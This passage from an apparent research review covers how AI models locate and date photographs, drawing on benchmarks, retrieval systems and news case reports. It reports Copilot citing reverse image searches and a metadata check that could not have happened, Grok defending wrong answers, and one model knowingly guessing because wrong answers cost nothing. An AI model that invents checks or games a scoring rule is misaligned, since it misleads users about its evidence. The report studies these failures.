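Requiring the models to examine the picture more carefully didn't help either. Zhang and Wang had three of the models fill in a checklist covering infrastructure, vegetation, architecture, script and terrain, adapted from the expert reasoning in *GeoRC*. Accuracy didn't change at illegible sites and changed by about one point at legible ones, again within the range of chance. The models did complete the checklist, writing "not visible" for 7% of the entries. They never wrote it for architecture, since a building always has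 something to describe, though not necessarily a distinguishing clue.

### Checking a claimed location

In the second task, GeoVerify, the model sees a photograph and the name of a place, and checks the claim that the photograph was taken within 150 m of that place. It answers yes or no and states its confidence from 0 to 1. Zhang and Wang had in mind a delivery or ride-hailing company that asks drivers to photograph each drop-off. For the false claims, they used real places between 150 m and 6 km from where the photograph was taken.

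Accuracy is a poor measure for this task. A model that always answers no rejects every false claim, even though it can't distinguish them from true ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates the ability to tell two cases apart from a general readiness to say yes. If $H$ is the share of true claims that a model accepts and $F$ is the share of false claims that it accepts, then

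$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 69% becomes 0.5 and 31% becomes −0.5. The sensitivity $d'$ is 0 for a model that answers yes equally often to true and false claims, and 1 for a model that answers yes to 69% of true claims and 31% of false ones. The response bias $c$ is negative if the model tends to answer yes and positive if it tends to answer no.

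| Model | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | $d'$ at 150–300 m | $d'$ at 3–6 km | False acceptances with confidence of 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 93.5% | 35.1% | 0.68 | 2.36 | 97.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.2% | 13.1% | 0.32 | 1.95 | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 44.4% | 18.8% | 0.51 | 1.13 | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 70.4% | 43.8% | 0.24 | 1.07 | 99.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% | 61.1% | 0.22 | 0.82 | 65.0% |

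No model reached a $d'$ of 1 when the claimed place was 150 to 300 m away, roughly the next street. Places farther away were easier to reject. Gemini's $d'$ passed 1 once the place was at least 300 m away, and Claude Opus 5's once it was at least 700 m away. Claude Haiku 4.5's did not pass 1 at any distance.

In the nearest band, neither model's answer comes close to settling whether the driver stopped at the right door. Gemini accepted about 79% of the false claims there, as calculated from $d'$ and $c$. A yes from Gemini is therefore only about 1.2 times as probable when the claim is true as when the photograph comes from the next street, so by Bayes' rule it barely changes the odds. Gemini says no much less often, but a no is about three times as probable when the claim is false as when it is true. For Claude Opus 5, a yes is about 1.4 times as probable when the claim is true, and a no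 is about 1.2 times as probable when it is false.

Some of the difficulty at close range may come from the labels. Each place has a single coordinate from Wikidata, so the claim that a photograph was taken in a large park could count as false if it was taken near the park's edge, even though most people would accept the claim.

Across all models and distances, 83.8% of false acceptances came with a confidence of 0.8 or more, but this share differed greatly between models. Ignoring every yes below 0.8 would remove about 90% of the false acceptances from Claude Opus 5 and none of those from Qwen3-VL 8B. It would probably also remove some of Claude Opus 5's correct acceptances.

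The models' answers depended on the pictures. When Zhang and Wang swapped the photograph for one from another continent, the models accepted 5% of the claims, and with a plain grey image they accepted none. Claude Haiku 4.5 did much worse than the others with the swapped photographs, accepting 18%. Averaged over the five models, the result was inconclusive by the criteria Zhang and Wang had set in advance, because sensitivity was low for nearby places, as the criteria required, but not high enough for distant ones.

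### Signs and landmarks that point the wrong way

Writing inside a photograph can suggest the wrong place. Signs in Holland, Michigan, can make a street look Dutch, and a slogan on a T-shirt in one news photograph misled chatbots. In *SIGNPOST-Bench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this effect by using an image editor to change the writing in 5,111 scenes while changing as little else as possible. Across 20 models, the median error was 282 km with the original signs and 1,347 km when the signs named a place on another continent. When the planted name had usable coordinates, 6.5% to 20.1% of answers, depending on the model, were within 50 km of the planted place.

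Li and colleagues also made versions with blank signs and versions with unrelated writing. Compared with blank signs, the unrelated writing increased the average error by 959 km and the conflicting place names increased it by 1,577 km. But the unrelated writing was in a different language or script, which is a real clue to location, so the 959 km increase doesn't measure the effect of a meaningless distraction.

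A model has no information that a sign has been edited, and signs are usually reliable, so it makes sense for the model to give the planted place some probability. The prompt required one pair of coordinates and prohibited refusals, so a model given an American-looking street with a Portuguese place name had to pick one location. A differential answer could have listed both and pointed out the conflict.

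Detecting the conflict didn't reliably lead to better answers. In a smaller test, a prompt designed to guard against misleading text raised the share of conflicts that Gemini 2.5 Flash detected from 14% to 49%, but lowered GPT-4o-mini's from 33% to 19%. Neither model improved at both detecting the conflict and locating the scene.

Landmarks can mislead in the same way. To measure how much, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HoloGeo*, compared a model's probabilities for the full picture with its probabilities when they masked the landmark. They also showed it the landmark alone, to find out which place the landmark suggested. Write $y_t$ for the true place and $y_r$ for the place the landmark suggests. Their measure of the harm is

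$$\text{BH} = \log\frac{P(y_t \mid \text{masked})}{P(y_r \mid \text{masked})} - \log\frac{P(y_t \mid \text{full})}{P(y_r \mid \text{full})}$$

One picture shows a structure resembling the Eiffel Tower in Hangzhou, China. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives China 60% and France 10% with the tower masked, and China 30% and France 60% with it visible. The odds go from 6 to 1 for China to 2 to 1 for France, a twelvefold shift, and the harm is the logarithm of 12. A landmark can also influence the model strongly without doing harm. The Merlion statue, for example, pulls the model towards Singapore, where it stands.

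Zhou and colleagues used these measures to collect 3,000 pictures in which the landmark made the wrong place more probable and shifted the odds against the true one. The median harm was 0.28. If they used natural logarithms, the typical landmark shifted the odds by a factor of about 1.3, much less than in the Hangzhou example. They chose the pictures because the landmarks had misled one model, so the collection can't show how common the problem is. They also removed geographically ambiguous pictures by hand, so the collection tests whether a model uses the rest of the scene, not whether it can report that two places fit equally well.

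They then trained a model, also called HoloGeo, to use more of the picture. On this collection it placed 27% of photographs within 25 km, compared with 17% for the model it started from and 31% for GPT-4o.

One of Zhou and colleagues' cases is a photograph of a medieval fortress above a river at Khotyn, in Ukraine, with a small green-domed church nearby. Two other geolocation models, Geo-R1 and GeoChat, placed it in Moldova, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to over-reliance on striking but ambiguous features, such as the fortress and the Orthodox architecture. HoloGeo correctly answered Khotyn, but the reasons it gave, including Orthodox domes and scattered rural houses, would fit Moldova about as well. It may just have recognised the fortress. Anyone relying on the general clues should have kept both countries as candidates, and could then have chosen between them by comparing the fortress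 with photographs of known ones.

HoloGeo's training wouldn't have encouraged that answer. A judge model rewards reasoning that draws on several clues, but it rejects any answer that gives "Unknown" or a vague place name instead of a specific country and city.

### Removing evidence

In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) tested whether a model's confidence falls when it has less evidence. The questions were about events in short videos, not locations, so the results are only indirect evidence about photographs. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 300 multiple-choice questions, first with up to 18 frames from each video and then with 6. Its average stated confidence fell by only 3.3%, from 0.832 to 0.804, and the probability it gave to its top option, calculated from its next-word probabilities, rose by 0.6%.

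Ortiz concludes that the model "does not know when it does not know". But neighbouring frames are often nearly identical, so 67% of the frames is not 67% of the information. The error rate rose only from 23.6% to 27.4%, so stated confidence should have fallen by about 4 percentage points, and it fell by about 3. Filtering by confidence also continued to work, since about 9% of answers with a stated confidence above 0.71 were wrong with either number of frames.

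Another test supports Ortiz's conclusion better. When the model saw frames from only the first half of each video, its accuracy was about 5 percentage points lower than with the full set of frames, but the average probability of its top option fell by only 1 point. Experiments with cropped photographs should compare the two drops in the same way. If cropping out a signpost reduces accuracy from 90% to 50%, confidence should also fall by 40 points, however small the signpost was, but it should stay the same if cropping out half the sky doesn't affect accuracy.

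### Knowing when not to answer

Two studies of indoor scenes include questions that a model should sometimes decline. The questions are about the sizes and positions of objects, not where or when a photograph was taken, but the model has the same choice between guessing, abstaining and looking for more evidence.

*Seeing Isn't Knowing* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents *SpatialUncertain*, a test built from computer-generated rooms. Some views hide the object in question, and others are misleading. For example, two identical chairs look different in size when the camera is much closer to one of them. Most of the eight models were misled by more than half of such views. Asking the models to assess the view first made them more cautious in general. In the scenes with hidden objects, GPT-5-mini correctly declined to answer 30% of the unanswerable questions, up from 8%, but its accuracy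 on the answerable ones fell from 66% to 55%.

Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned the open-weight model Qwen2.5-VL 7B on examples of both problems. Before training, it followed the misleading appearance in 66% of cases, abstained in 27% and gave the true size relation in 4%. Afterwards, it abstained in 86.2% and gave the true relation in 13.8%. Training removed nearly all the misled answers, but mostly by teaching the model to abstain.

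Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the view contained the answer. When two objects stand on the same floor, geometry can sometimes reveal their real sizes even from a poor angle. A model that abstains in such a case still has to learn to use the available evidence, as does a model that can't choose between Galicia and northern Portugal when signposts are clearly visible.

The same study tested whether models request another view when they need one. When told to choose the most informative of five views, GPT-5.4 did so 71% of the time. When it first had to decide whether the current view was good enough, it succeeded only 28.5% of the time, counting both correct answers and correct requests for a better view. So a model may be able to identify which extra photograph would help but fail to detect that it needs one. In one comparison, a better view raised the share of correct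 answers from 25% to 51%, whereas adding a depth map to the misleading view raised it to 33% and also produced more misled answers.

In *Seeking in Space*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) let models move through photographs of real rooms for up to 40 steps before answering. For some questions the researchers hid every view of the relevant object, so the correct reply was "cannot determine". Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 74.0 out of 100, although it declined none of these questions. In 37.4% of its episodes it noted that it had never seen an object and then answered anyway. In one note it wrote, "table never seen, so Q2 and Q3 are guesses".

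Never declining to answer was a sensible strategy because the score, like ordinary right-or-wrong marking, didn't penalise wrong answers. Liu and colleagues' published rates also imply that only about 7% of the questions were unanswerable, so a model lost little by answering them all.

GPT-6.1 Terra's refusals followed the evidence most closely. It declined 84% of the unanswerable questions and scored 87% on the answerable ones it attempted. But it attempted only 61% of the answerable questions, and its overall score was 55.1. Many of its refusals were about objects it had seen in images that were no longer in its memory, which kept only the starting view and the eight most recent views.

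Which of the two models ranks higher depends on the penalty for a mistake. If we count each partly correct distance estimate as a fraction of a correct answer, about 26% of Claude Opus 5.5's answers were wrong, while GPT-6.1 Terra gave wrong answers to about 8% of all questions. Terra would rank higher if each mistake lost slightly more than one point. By the threshold formula, that is about the right penalty for a user who wants an answer only when it is more likely right than wrong.

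## Case reports of news photographs given the wrong place and date

In 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested seven chatbots on ten published photographs by professional photojournalists, all of events that often attract misinformation. The researchers asked whether each picture was real, and who took it, where and when. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*, only 14 of 280 queries produced the right place, date and photographer.

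That 5% is a harsh measure, because nothing in a photograph shows who took it, and a chatbot usually has to find a published copy to get the name. The chatbots did best on places, worse on dates and worst on photographers. So the result doesn't conflict with the top models' much better scores in Bellingcat's later test, which asked only for the place.

GPT-5, the newest model tested, got all three details right just over a quarter of the time. If each chatbot received the same number of queries, GPT-5 gave about 11 of the 14 correct answers, and the other six together gave about three in 240 attempts. GPT-5 sometimes appeared to run a reverse image search and gave links to pages containing the photograph.

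### Searching with words

The other chatbots seemed instead to describe the picture in words, search the web for those words, and refine the search as they went. OpenAI's o4-mini-high used this method on a photograph of a house in Azgour, Morocco, taken after the 2023 earthquake, and mistook it for one of a shelled kitchen in Kharkiv, Ukraine. Both pictures fit the description "photo of partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen".

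The Kharkiv picture was a look-alike. The description leaves out the exact shape of the damage and the layout of the room, which a checker would compare to see whether the two photographs show the same kitchen.

Searching with words can work when the picture contains good clues. One photograph showed people walking through floodwater in Valencia, Spain, on 30 October 2024. The search chatbot Perplexity used a number plate that looked Spanish, stucco walls with brick or stone trim, and the muddy brown water to find the flood, the date and eventually the photographer. This was the only one of the ten photographs that Perplexity got right.

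Grok, xAI's chatbot, picked up many of the same clues in its Deep Research mode. But somebody in the picture was wearing a "Venice Beach" shirt, so Grok narrowed its search to Venice Beach in California and Venice in Italy. It chose Italy because the other clues were European.

People wear Venice Beach shirts in many cities, so the shirt should hardly have changed the odds between Valencia and Venice. Grok's worse mistake was to rule out every place not called Venice. After that, it could use the European clues only to choose between two wrong answers. If it had kept some probability for "none of these", the Spanish number plate could have brought Spain back into consideration.

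Most of the chatbots correctly placed a May 2025 photograph of Pope Leo XIV at the Vatican, but named one of his predecessors, usually Francis, and so got the date wrong. Columbia Journalism Review suggests they did so because there are far more pictures of the earlier popes. A model also can't recognise a pope elected after its training data ends unless it looks him up.

### Confident errors and hedged successes

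Some of the wrong answers came with detailed evidence. Microsoft's Copilot misidentified a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar as a picture of Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow, taken by "John Smith" on 23 June 2025. A user who saw only the reply would have had good reason to trust it, because it listed checks that supposedly confirmed the answer. These included three reverse image searches, a search of US copyright records and a reading of the metadata, although the image was a screenshot with no metadata.

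Other chatbots hedged correct answers with words such as "likely" and "appears to be". Hedging is appropriate if a chatbot has found only a picture that fits its description, though Columbia Journalism Review counts it as a weakness. The practice should be judged by whether hedged answers are wrong more often than confident ones. But the hedging didn't always depend on the evidence. Some chatbots called a downloaded photograph AI-generated and a screenshot of the same photograph real, or the reverse. The chatbots also declined or expressed doubt less often with Deep Research turned on, but their extra answers weren't necessarily correct.

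Every chatbot labelled at least one of the ten real photographs as AI-generated, and o4-mini-high labelled six that way. GPT-5 gave this label to a Reuters photograph from Gaza, and the reason in its output was that a thorough search had not found the photograph in reputable news outlets.

This argument would be weak even with a true reverse image search. In Tonglet and colleagues' test, Google's search found usable pages for only 66% of the previously published pictures. Since no search can find unpublished pictures, one failed search cuts the odds of earlier publication to about a third of what they were. A search that relies on a description probably misses more published pictures, so its failure is even weaker evidence. An unpublished photograph can still be genuine.

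### Thirty-nine errors in five months

The models the Tow Center tested are now old, but the British fact-checking charity Full Fact published a more recent check in August 2026. Starting in February, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models just before their article came out, then again afterwards. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and 6 after. Many of these entries cover several models, so the number of wrong answers was higher.

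About half of the 33 earlier errors involved fake or staged material that a model labelled genuine. In ten others, a model assigned real material to the wrong place, date or event. Nine of those ten involved videos, and the tenth involved a picture of a traffic jam in Armenia. Grok identified it as people leaving Crimea because of fuel shortages, and Gemini 2.5 Pro identified it as the Burning Man festival in Nevada in 2023.

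Models can go wrong whether they accept or reject a false claim, as they did with a video of a fire in Glasgow. Grok accepted the claim that the video showed an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT rejected that claim but invented an older origin, a residential fire on a named street in Tel Aviv in October 2024. One Gemini model also called it old footage from that month. These last two answers were just as wrong about the place, though they might have been more convincing to a user who knew that people often reuse old videos.

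Models got dates wrong even when the event was familiar. Four of the five models mistook a video of the September 2025 Unite the Kingdom march for the march of the same name in May 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated the mistake after Full Fact had published the correct date.

OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a developer connection rather than the ordinary ChatGPT, and had often supplied links to social media posts rather than the image or video files. The second objection is serious because a model may not have had access to the picture behind a link. That could explain why ChatGPT identified an AI-generated image of a political rally in Wigan as a car boot sale, and Gemini 3.1 Pro identified it as the back of a bus. These errors are therefore better evidence of the answers users get from such a system than of how well the model interprets photographs.

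Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and reported that its public website "consistently debunked" the same claims. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact contacted it, when Full Fact's articles were already available. Finding the answer in a fact-check is useful, but people also ask chatbots about pictures that no one has checked yet.

### The graves at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of US and Israeli attacks on Iran, a strike hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Two days later Reuters published an aerial photograph of machines still digging graves that, according to the caption, were for the victims.

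The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493* records that Gemini and Grok reportedly misidentified the photograph as disaster imagery from Turkey or Indonesia. ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it for Iran War Content* (2026) adds that Grok named Jakarta, then explained the same images differently in other replies. ASL19 is the organisation behind the Persian-language fact-checking service Factnameh.

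It was reasonable to suspect that the burial picture was an old photograph with a new caption. Tuquero (2026), in *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation*, found that old footage was circulating as if it showed the war. Jakarta was also a reasonable location to consider, because the fact-checking site Fact Crescendo had earlier traced another circulating burial picture to Rorotan, a cemetery in north Jakarta that received Covid-19 victims. But to conclude that this picture also came from Rorotan, a checker would need an older copy of it or a match with the cemetery's layout.

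On 3 March, before any search, a chatbot could have given a differential answer like this, with illustrative probabilities: "The photograph most likely shows Minab in early March 2026, as the caption states (about 60%). It could also be an older photograph with a new caption, showing Rorotan cemetery in Jakarta in 2021 (15%), a burial ground in Turkey after the 2023 earthquakes (10%), or an older mass burial somewhere else (15%). The rows of new graves and the digging machines fit all of these. A copy from before 28 February would rule out Minab. If a search finds none, you could compare the paths and boundaries with satellite images of the cemeteries in Minab and Jakarta. White crosses or Indonesian flags on neighbouring graves would favour Rorotan."

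The clue about crosses and flags comes from a Nepal News description of Rorotan. Their presence is evidence for Rorotan, but their absence isn't evidence against it, because a newly dug section wouldn't have decorations yet.

Searching for an older copy was the quickest test. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, ran a reverse image search and traced the photograph to a post by Iran's foreign minister and to Reuters' page of 2 March. If we apply the 66% success rate to all the older candidates, failing to find an earlier copy raises the probability of Minab from 60% to about 82%, and lowers Jakarta to 7% and Turkey to 5%. The Reuters caption shouldn't add much support for Minab, because Reuters credited the picture to Iranian sources and Iran was a party to the war.

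Alt News then found that another photograph of the burial site, from the Iranian embassy in India, matched the view of Minab's cemetery on Google Maps. This established the place but didn't by itself establish the date, since somebody could have photographed an earlier burial in the same cemetery.

Satellite images established when the photograph was taken. Human Rights Watch (2026) obtained an image from 1 March, less than a day after the strike, showing workers preparing the soil in one plot. By 4 March, the upper half of that plot contained rows of newly dug graves, so a photograph of those rows must have been taken after the 1 March image. Aerial pictures published on 2 March showed at least 100 grave locations, with digging under way at 83.

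Human Rights Watch could not verify that all 100 graves were for people killed at the school. A careful answer could therefore give a probability close to 100% that the photograph was taken in Minab in March 2026 and still leave part of the caption unconfirmed.

It is less clear how Grok came to give Jakarta as the location. On 3 March an Indian lawyer posted that the picture showed Indonesia during Covid, and Alt News reports that the post had more than 600,000 views. Grok may have picked up the claim from posts like this, or people may have taken it from Grok. If both happened, the post and Grok's answer would look like two pieces of evidence for Jakarta but should count as only one.

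Chatbots also misjudged other pictures from Minab, placing real footage elsewhere and accepting a fake image as real. Grok attributed footage of the school to a 2014 attack in Peshawar, Pakistan, but the German broadcaster DW found that footage of that attack looks entirely different. Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro both accepted an AI-generated picture of the children's funeral as real. Full Fact reports that several burial shrouds in the picture carried identical portraits, and that the account behind the earliest copy it could find acknowledged using AI.

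### Gaza, Yemen and Iraq

In the summer of 2025, Grok repeatedly misidentified new photographs of hunger in Gaza as old ones from other wars. A few weeks later, a broadcaster made the opposite mistake with a photograph from Yemen.

| Photograph | Wrong attribution | Actual origin |
|---|---|---|
| Girl begging for food, Associated Press | Grok: near Sinjar, Iraq, August 2014 | Gaza City, 26 July 2025 |
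| Yazan Abu Ful, aged two, Associated Press | Grok: hospital in Hodeida, Yemen, 2016 | Gaza City, 23 July 2025 |
| Mariam Dawwas, aged nine, AFP | Grok: Amal Hussain, Yemen, October 2018 | Gaza City, 2 August 2025 |
| Malnourished boy in a hospital bed, Reuters | TRT World: used for a story on Gaza, August 2025 | Hodeida, Yemen, 2016 |

*Grok, is that Gaza?* (Orsini and Mahieddine, 2025) reports that after Grok's mistake about the photograph of Mariam Dawwas, people accused Aymeric Caron, a French member of parliament who had posted it, of spreading disinformation. When users challenged Grok, its replies first defended the answer and eventually acknowledged the error, but the next day it again gave Yemen as the location. Louis de Diesbach, a researcher in the ethics of technology, explained that correcting a chatbot in conversation changes neither its training data nor the fine-tuning that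 shapes its answers.

Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, also placed the photograph in Yemen. This agreement is weak evidence that the photograph was taken there, because models trained on many of the same pictures can make the same mistake. Le Chat had trained partly on AFP's articles, but a new photograph isn't in a model's training data, so the model has to look it up.

Diesbach told AFP that a chatbot asked for the origin of such an image might typically list Yemen, Gaza and "pretty much any country where there is famine". That list would have been a better answer than Yemen alone if the chatbot had only the picture. It would still have been a poor final answer, because AFP had a record of who took the photograph, where and when.

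The same kind of record settled the other two Gaza cases. DW's *Fact check* (2025) traced the picture of the girl to a set of 11 Associated Press photographs from a community kitchen, and found another picture of her from a different angle. In *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot*, Atkinson (2025) found the date and place of the photographs of Yazan Abu Ful in the agency's library.

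Grok's error about Yazan may have come from captions of similar pictures. Its reply, as Atkinson quotes it, spells the name of the Yemeni city "Houdieda", an unusual spelling that also appears in the caption of the Reuters photograph from 2016. One shared misspelling doesn't prove that Grok relied on that caption, but we would expect it if Grok had matched the scene to a similar photograph and adopted its place and date. Adam Berry, a data scientist who spoke to Atkinson, suggested that Grok may also repeat phrases that fact-checkers often use. If so, "They do not depict current events in Gaza" may have been a stock phrase rather than the result of a check.

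The JC, a British Jewish newspaper, reported that the Turkish broadcaster TRT World had used the Reuters photograph in a social media post about hunger in Gaza. The same picture had appeared in a Reuters article in September 2016. "Yemen, 2016" was therefore right for this photograph but wrong for those of Yazan, although all of them showed malnourished children. A chatbot that gave that answer every time would have exposed one misleading post but also discredited genuine reporting.

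A claim that a photograph is recycled implies that an older copy exists, so a checker can ask to see it. The 2016 article provides one for the TRT World picture. A chatbot that can't show an older copy should present "an old photograph from Yemen" as one candidate, along with the search that would confirm it.

### How often chatbots get it right

None of these cases shows how often chatbots place photographs correctly. Journalists report errors, especially those with consequences, and rarely write about correct answers. Full Fact chose its questions before it saw the replies, which makes its sample fairer, but it doesn't say how many questions it asked, so its 39 errors can't be turned into an error rate. The Tow Center gives a total, but it covers only ten photographs, of a kind that often attracts false claims.

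People ask so many questions that a model with almost any level of accuracy will produce plenty of incidents. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined Grok's replies during the 12-day war of June 2025. Euronews (2025) reports that the researchers analysed 130,000 posts and estimated that about a third, or roughly 43,000, answered requests to verify something. Grok would have made about 430 errors in those replies if it were 99% accurate, and more than 21,000 if it were 50% accurate. A journalist could have found ten striking mistakes in either case.

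Grok probably also appears in these reports more often than its accuracy alone would explain, because it answers publicly on X, where anyone can find and share its mistakes. Most conversations with ChatGPT or Gemini are private. Comparing chatbots on the same picture is more informative. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026) reports that Grok repeatedly called an altered picture from a White House dinner authentic, while ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it and Copilot cited insufficient evidence. But one picture isn't enough to rank the chatbots, and this one tested authenticity rather than place or date.

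Collections of successes have the opposite bias. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) counted 560 replies up to the ceasefire of 8 April in which Grok mentioned Factnameh, including some that drew on Factnameh's findings about Minab. The Minab replies show that Grok could find and use good evidence about an event on which it also made serious errors. But all 560 replies come from conversations in which Grok cited a fact-checker, so they can't provide an accuracy rate either.

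The wording of the question also varies from one incident to the next. AAP's *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* describes an exchange in which a user asked whether the picture of the girl was from 2014, and Grok agreed that it was. The user had supplied the year, so the exchange doesn't show what Grok would have answered without it. ASL19 found that Grok's answers about one AI-generated video of falling missiles depended on the language. In English, Grok called the video real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel and gave a date, but in Arabic it linked the video to Gaza.

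Alex Mahadevan, director of the media literacy project MediaWise, advised ASL19's readers to replace "Is this real?" with narrower questions, such as which details are unclear and what they would need to confirm elsewhere. This comes close to asking for the evidence part of a differential answer. Asking about the same photographs again in this form wouldn't be a fair test of the advice, because fact-checks of them are now online and a chatbot with web search can look up the answers.

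## Retrieval experiments on telling the same photograph from a similar one

A search tool gives a model pictures and pages, but the model still has to work out how each one relates to the photograph. *SAFE-MR* (Ni, 2026) illustrates this with a real aerial picture of a flooded town and an invented caption that places it in "City A" in 2025. A news report of a flood in City A proves very little, because nothing in it links that flood to this picture. A record from Japan's Geospatial Information Authority establishes where and when the picture was taken, because it contains the same image and lists the place as Mabi, in the city of Kurashiki, and the date as 9 July 2018.

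A search could also have returned less useful pictures:

| Retrieved picture | What it can establish about the flood photograph |
|---|---|
| The same aerial image in an archive | Place and date, if the record is reliable |
| A photograph of the same streets, taken on a dry day | Place only |
| An aerial photograph of another flooded town | Neither |

A model with search tools can work through the results in five steps:

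1. **Retrieve.** Search with the whole image, with crops of it, and with words taken from it, since each method finds pages that the others miss.
2. **Classify the relation.** Sort each result provisionally as a copy, another photograph of the same scene, or a look-alike.
3. **Compare local details.** In a copy, even temporary details match, such as people's poses and the edges of shadows. In another photograph of the same scene, the permanent details match once we allow for the camera's position, but people, cars and weather may differ. In a look-alike, only the general description matches.
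4. **Check the earliest date.** Look for the oldest copy, which sets the latest possible date. The actual date has to come from someone in a position to know it.
5. **Count independent sources.** Pages that took their caption from the same place count once.

Researchers have automated several of these steps, though mostly in separate systems.

### What copies contribute

*COVE* (Tonglet, Thiem and Gurevych, 2025) describes a system that works out an image's context and then uses it to check a caption. The system runs a reverse image search and collects the captions of web images that are nearly identical to the photograph. It adds a VLM's description of the photograph and any Wikipedia entries that seem to match, then asks the language model Llama 3 for the date, the location and five other items. If the evidence doesn't contain the answer, Llama 3 should reply "Unknown".

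Most of COVE's success with dates and places comes from the web captions. In two runs on news photographs that differed only in whether the system had these captions, removing them cut the date score from 48 to 8 out of 100 and the location score from 55 to 10. (Both scores fall as the answer gets further from the truth, in years or in thousands of kilometres.)

The main tests used two collections, one of news photographs and the other of 624 pictures that fact-checkers had investigated, mostly from South Asia and East Africa.

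| COVE's results | News photographs | Fact-checked photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact date correct | 30.7% | 1.1% |
| Date score | 41.5 | 7.0 |
| Location score | 51.6 | 28.9 |

COVE beat an earlier system on all of these measures, but 1.1% is very low, partly because of the experiment's design. For the fact-checked pictures, Tonglet and colleagues gave COVE only web page titles, to keep the comparison with other systems fair. They acknowledge that this left out publication dates, so COVE couldn't carry out the fourth step.

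When the date is missing, COVE tries to infer it from the rest of the context. If it knows the event and the location, for example, it writes up to three questions, looks for answers in Wikipedia, and asks Llama 3 whether the answers determine the date. This step raised the date score on the fact-checked pictures from 3.3 to 7.0.

COVE answered "Unknown" less often than the earlier system for both dates and locations, but the researchers don't report how often, or whether it abstained on the right pictures. Their analysis of mistakes in the caption check gives a rough idea. On the fact-checked pictures, wrong context items accounted for more of the mistakes (57%) than missing items did (37%). A missing date contributed to 26% of the mistakes and a missing location to 27%.

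### Searching with words and comparing with pictures

Reverse image search does worse than a careful text search at finding the source of altered video. In *When Seeing Is Not Believing*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) present EVID-Bench, a set of 222 videos that they had edited or partly generated with AI. They ran 16 frames from each video through Google Lens, took the top ten results for each frame, and found the source footage for 26% of the videos. The best text search found it for 60%, with at most six candidates per video.

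The EVID-Bench agent uses a description to find candidate videos, then checks each one by comparing its frames with the input. It starts with a few frames and discards the candidate if the two seem unrelated. If they seem related, it compares more frames, decides what evidence is still missing and writes a new query. These checks may explain why the results seem to conflict with the Tow Center's findings, where searching with a description led a chatbot to confuse kitchens in Morocco and Ukraine.

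With this method, GPT-5.5 identified 88% of the false points in videos that put real footage into a false context, such as the wrong time or place, but only 11% in videos with swapped faces. Accuracy peaked at six rounds of searching because later rounds brought in irrelevant material.

Yu and colleagues also found that the agent often stopped once it had a matching source, without checking whether the source explained what was false. The equivalent mistake with a photograph would be to find a copy from 2021, adopt its caption, and never look for the 2015 copy, which has a different caption.

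A study of street scenes gives a more direct comparison of words and pictures. Abu Lehyeh, Jung and Wshah (2026), in *What Words Keep of a Place*, matched street panoramas from four American cities to satellite images of the same spots. A trained image-matching system put the right satellite image first 94% of the time. The researchers took the 591 cases where it failed and asked a VLM to reorder its top ten candidates:

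| What the VLM received | Right image ranked first |
|---|---|
| The pictures | 23.5% |
| Written descriptions of the pictures | 10.7% |
| Both | 11.0% |
| (Chance) | 8.6% |

The descriptions were nearly useless for telling these candidates apart, and adding them to the pictures removed most of the pictures' advantage. The researchers tried only one way of combining the two, so a better method may exist. Even so, this is a good reason to give a model the retrieved image itself and not just a summary of it.

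### Sorting the results

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *RW-Post*, describe a fact-checking system, AgentFact, that carries out the classification step explicitly. After a reverse image search, a language model with image input compares the posted picture with each result and chooses one of three labels:

- the two are nearly identical and may come from the same source;
- they show the same event, but differ in angle, timing or framing;
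- they have no close relationship.

AgentFact keeps pictures with either of the first two labels. It then looks for signs of tampering and compares the claim with the text of the page where the retrieved picture appeared, including any dates and locations.

These labels are close to the three kinds of picture that matter here, but they are based on events. A photograph of the same street taken five years earlier shows a different event, so the model might well discard it, even though it could establish where the photograph in question was taken. For provenance questions, it would be better to record separately whether the place is the same and whether the occasion is the same.

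Xu and colleagues don't report how often the model chooses the right label. When they removed the image-search component from an early version of AgentFact, accuracy on the claims fell from 57.0% to 53.4%. Removing the text search cut it to 37.3%. The first drop reflects everything the image-search component does, so the effect of the sorting alone is unknown.

In one case, AgentFact reached the right verdict without finding out where the picture came from. It correctly rejected a claim that a photograph showed 26 corrupt Chinese politicians shortly before their execution, but one of its two pieces of evidence was a search page of stock photographs of death-row inmates. Human fact-checkers had found the picture's original caption, which identified a sentencing rally in Wenzhou in 2004. If verdict, place and date were scored separately, AgentFact would have received full marks for the verdict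 only.

Other photographs of the same event can also show what written accounts leave out. AgentFact rejected a genuine picture of Bono, Paul McCartney and Freddie Mercury together at Live Aid in 1985 because the pages it found confirmed that they performed there but not that they appeared together. The fact-checkers had video of Bono and Mercury sharing a microphone, and archive photographs with McCartney beside them.

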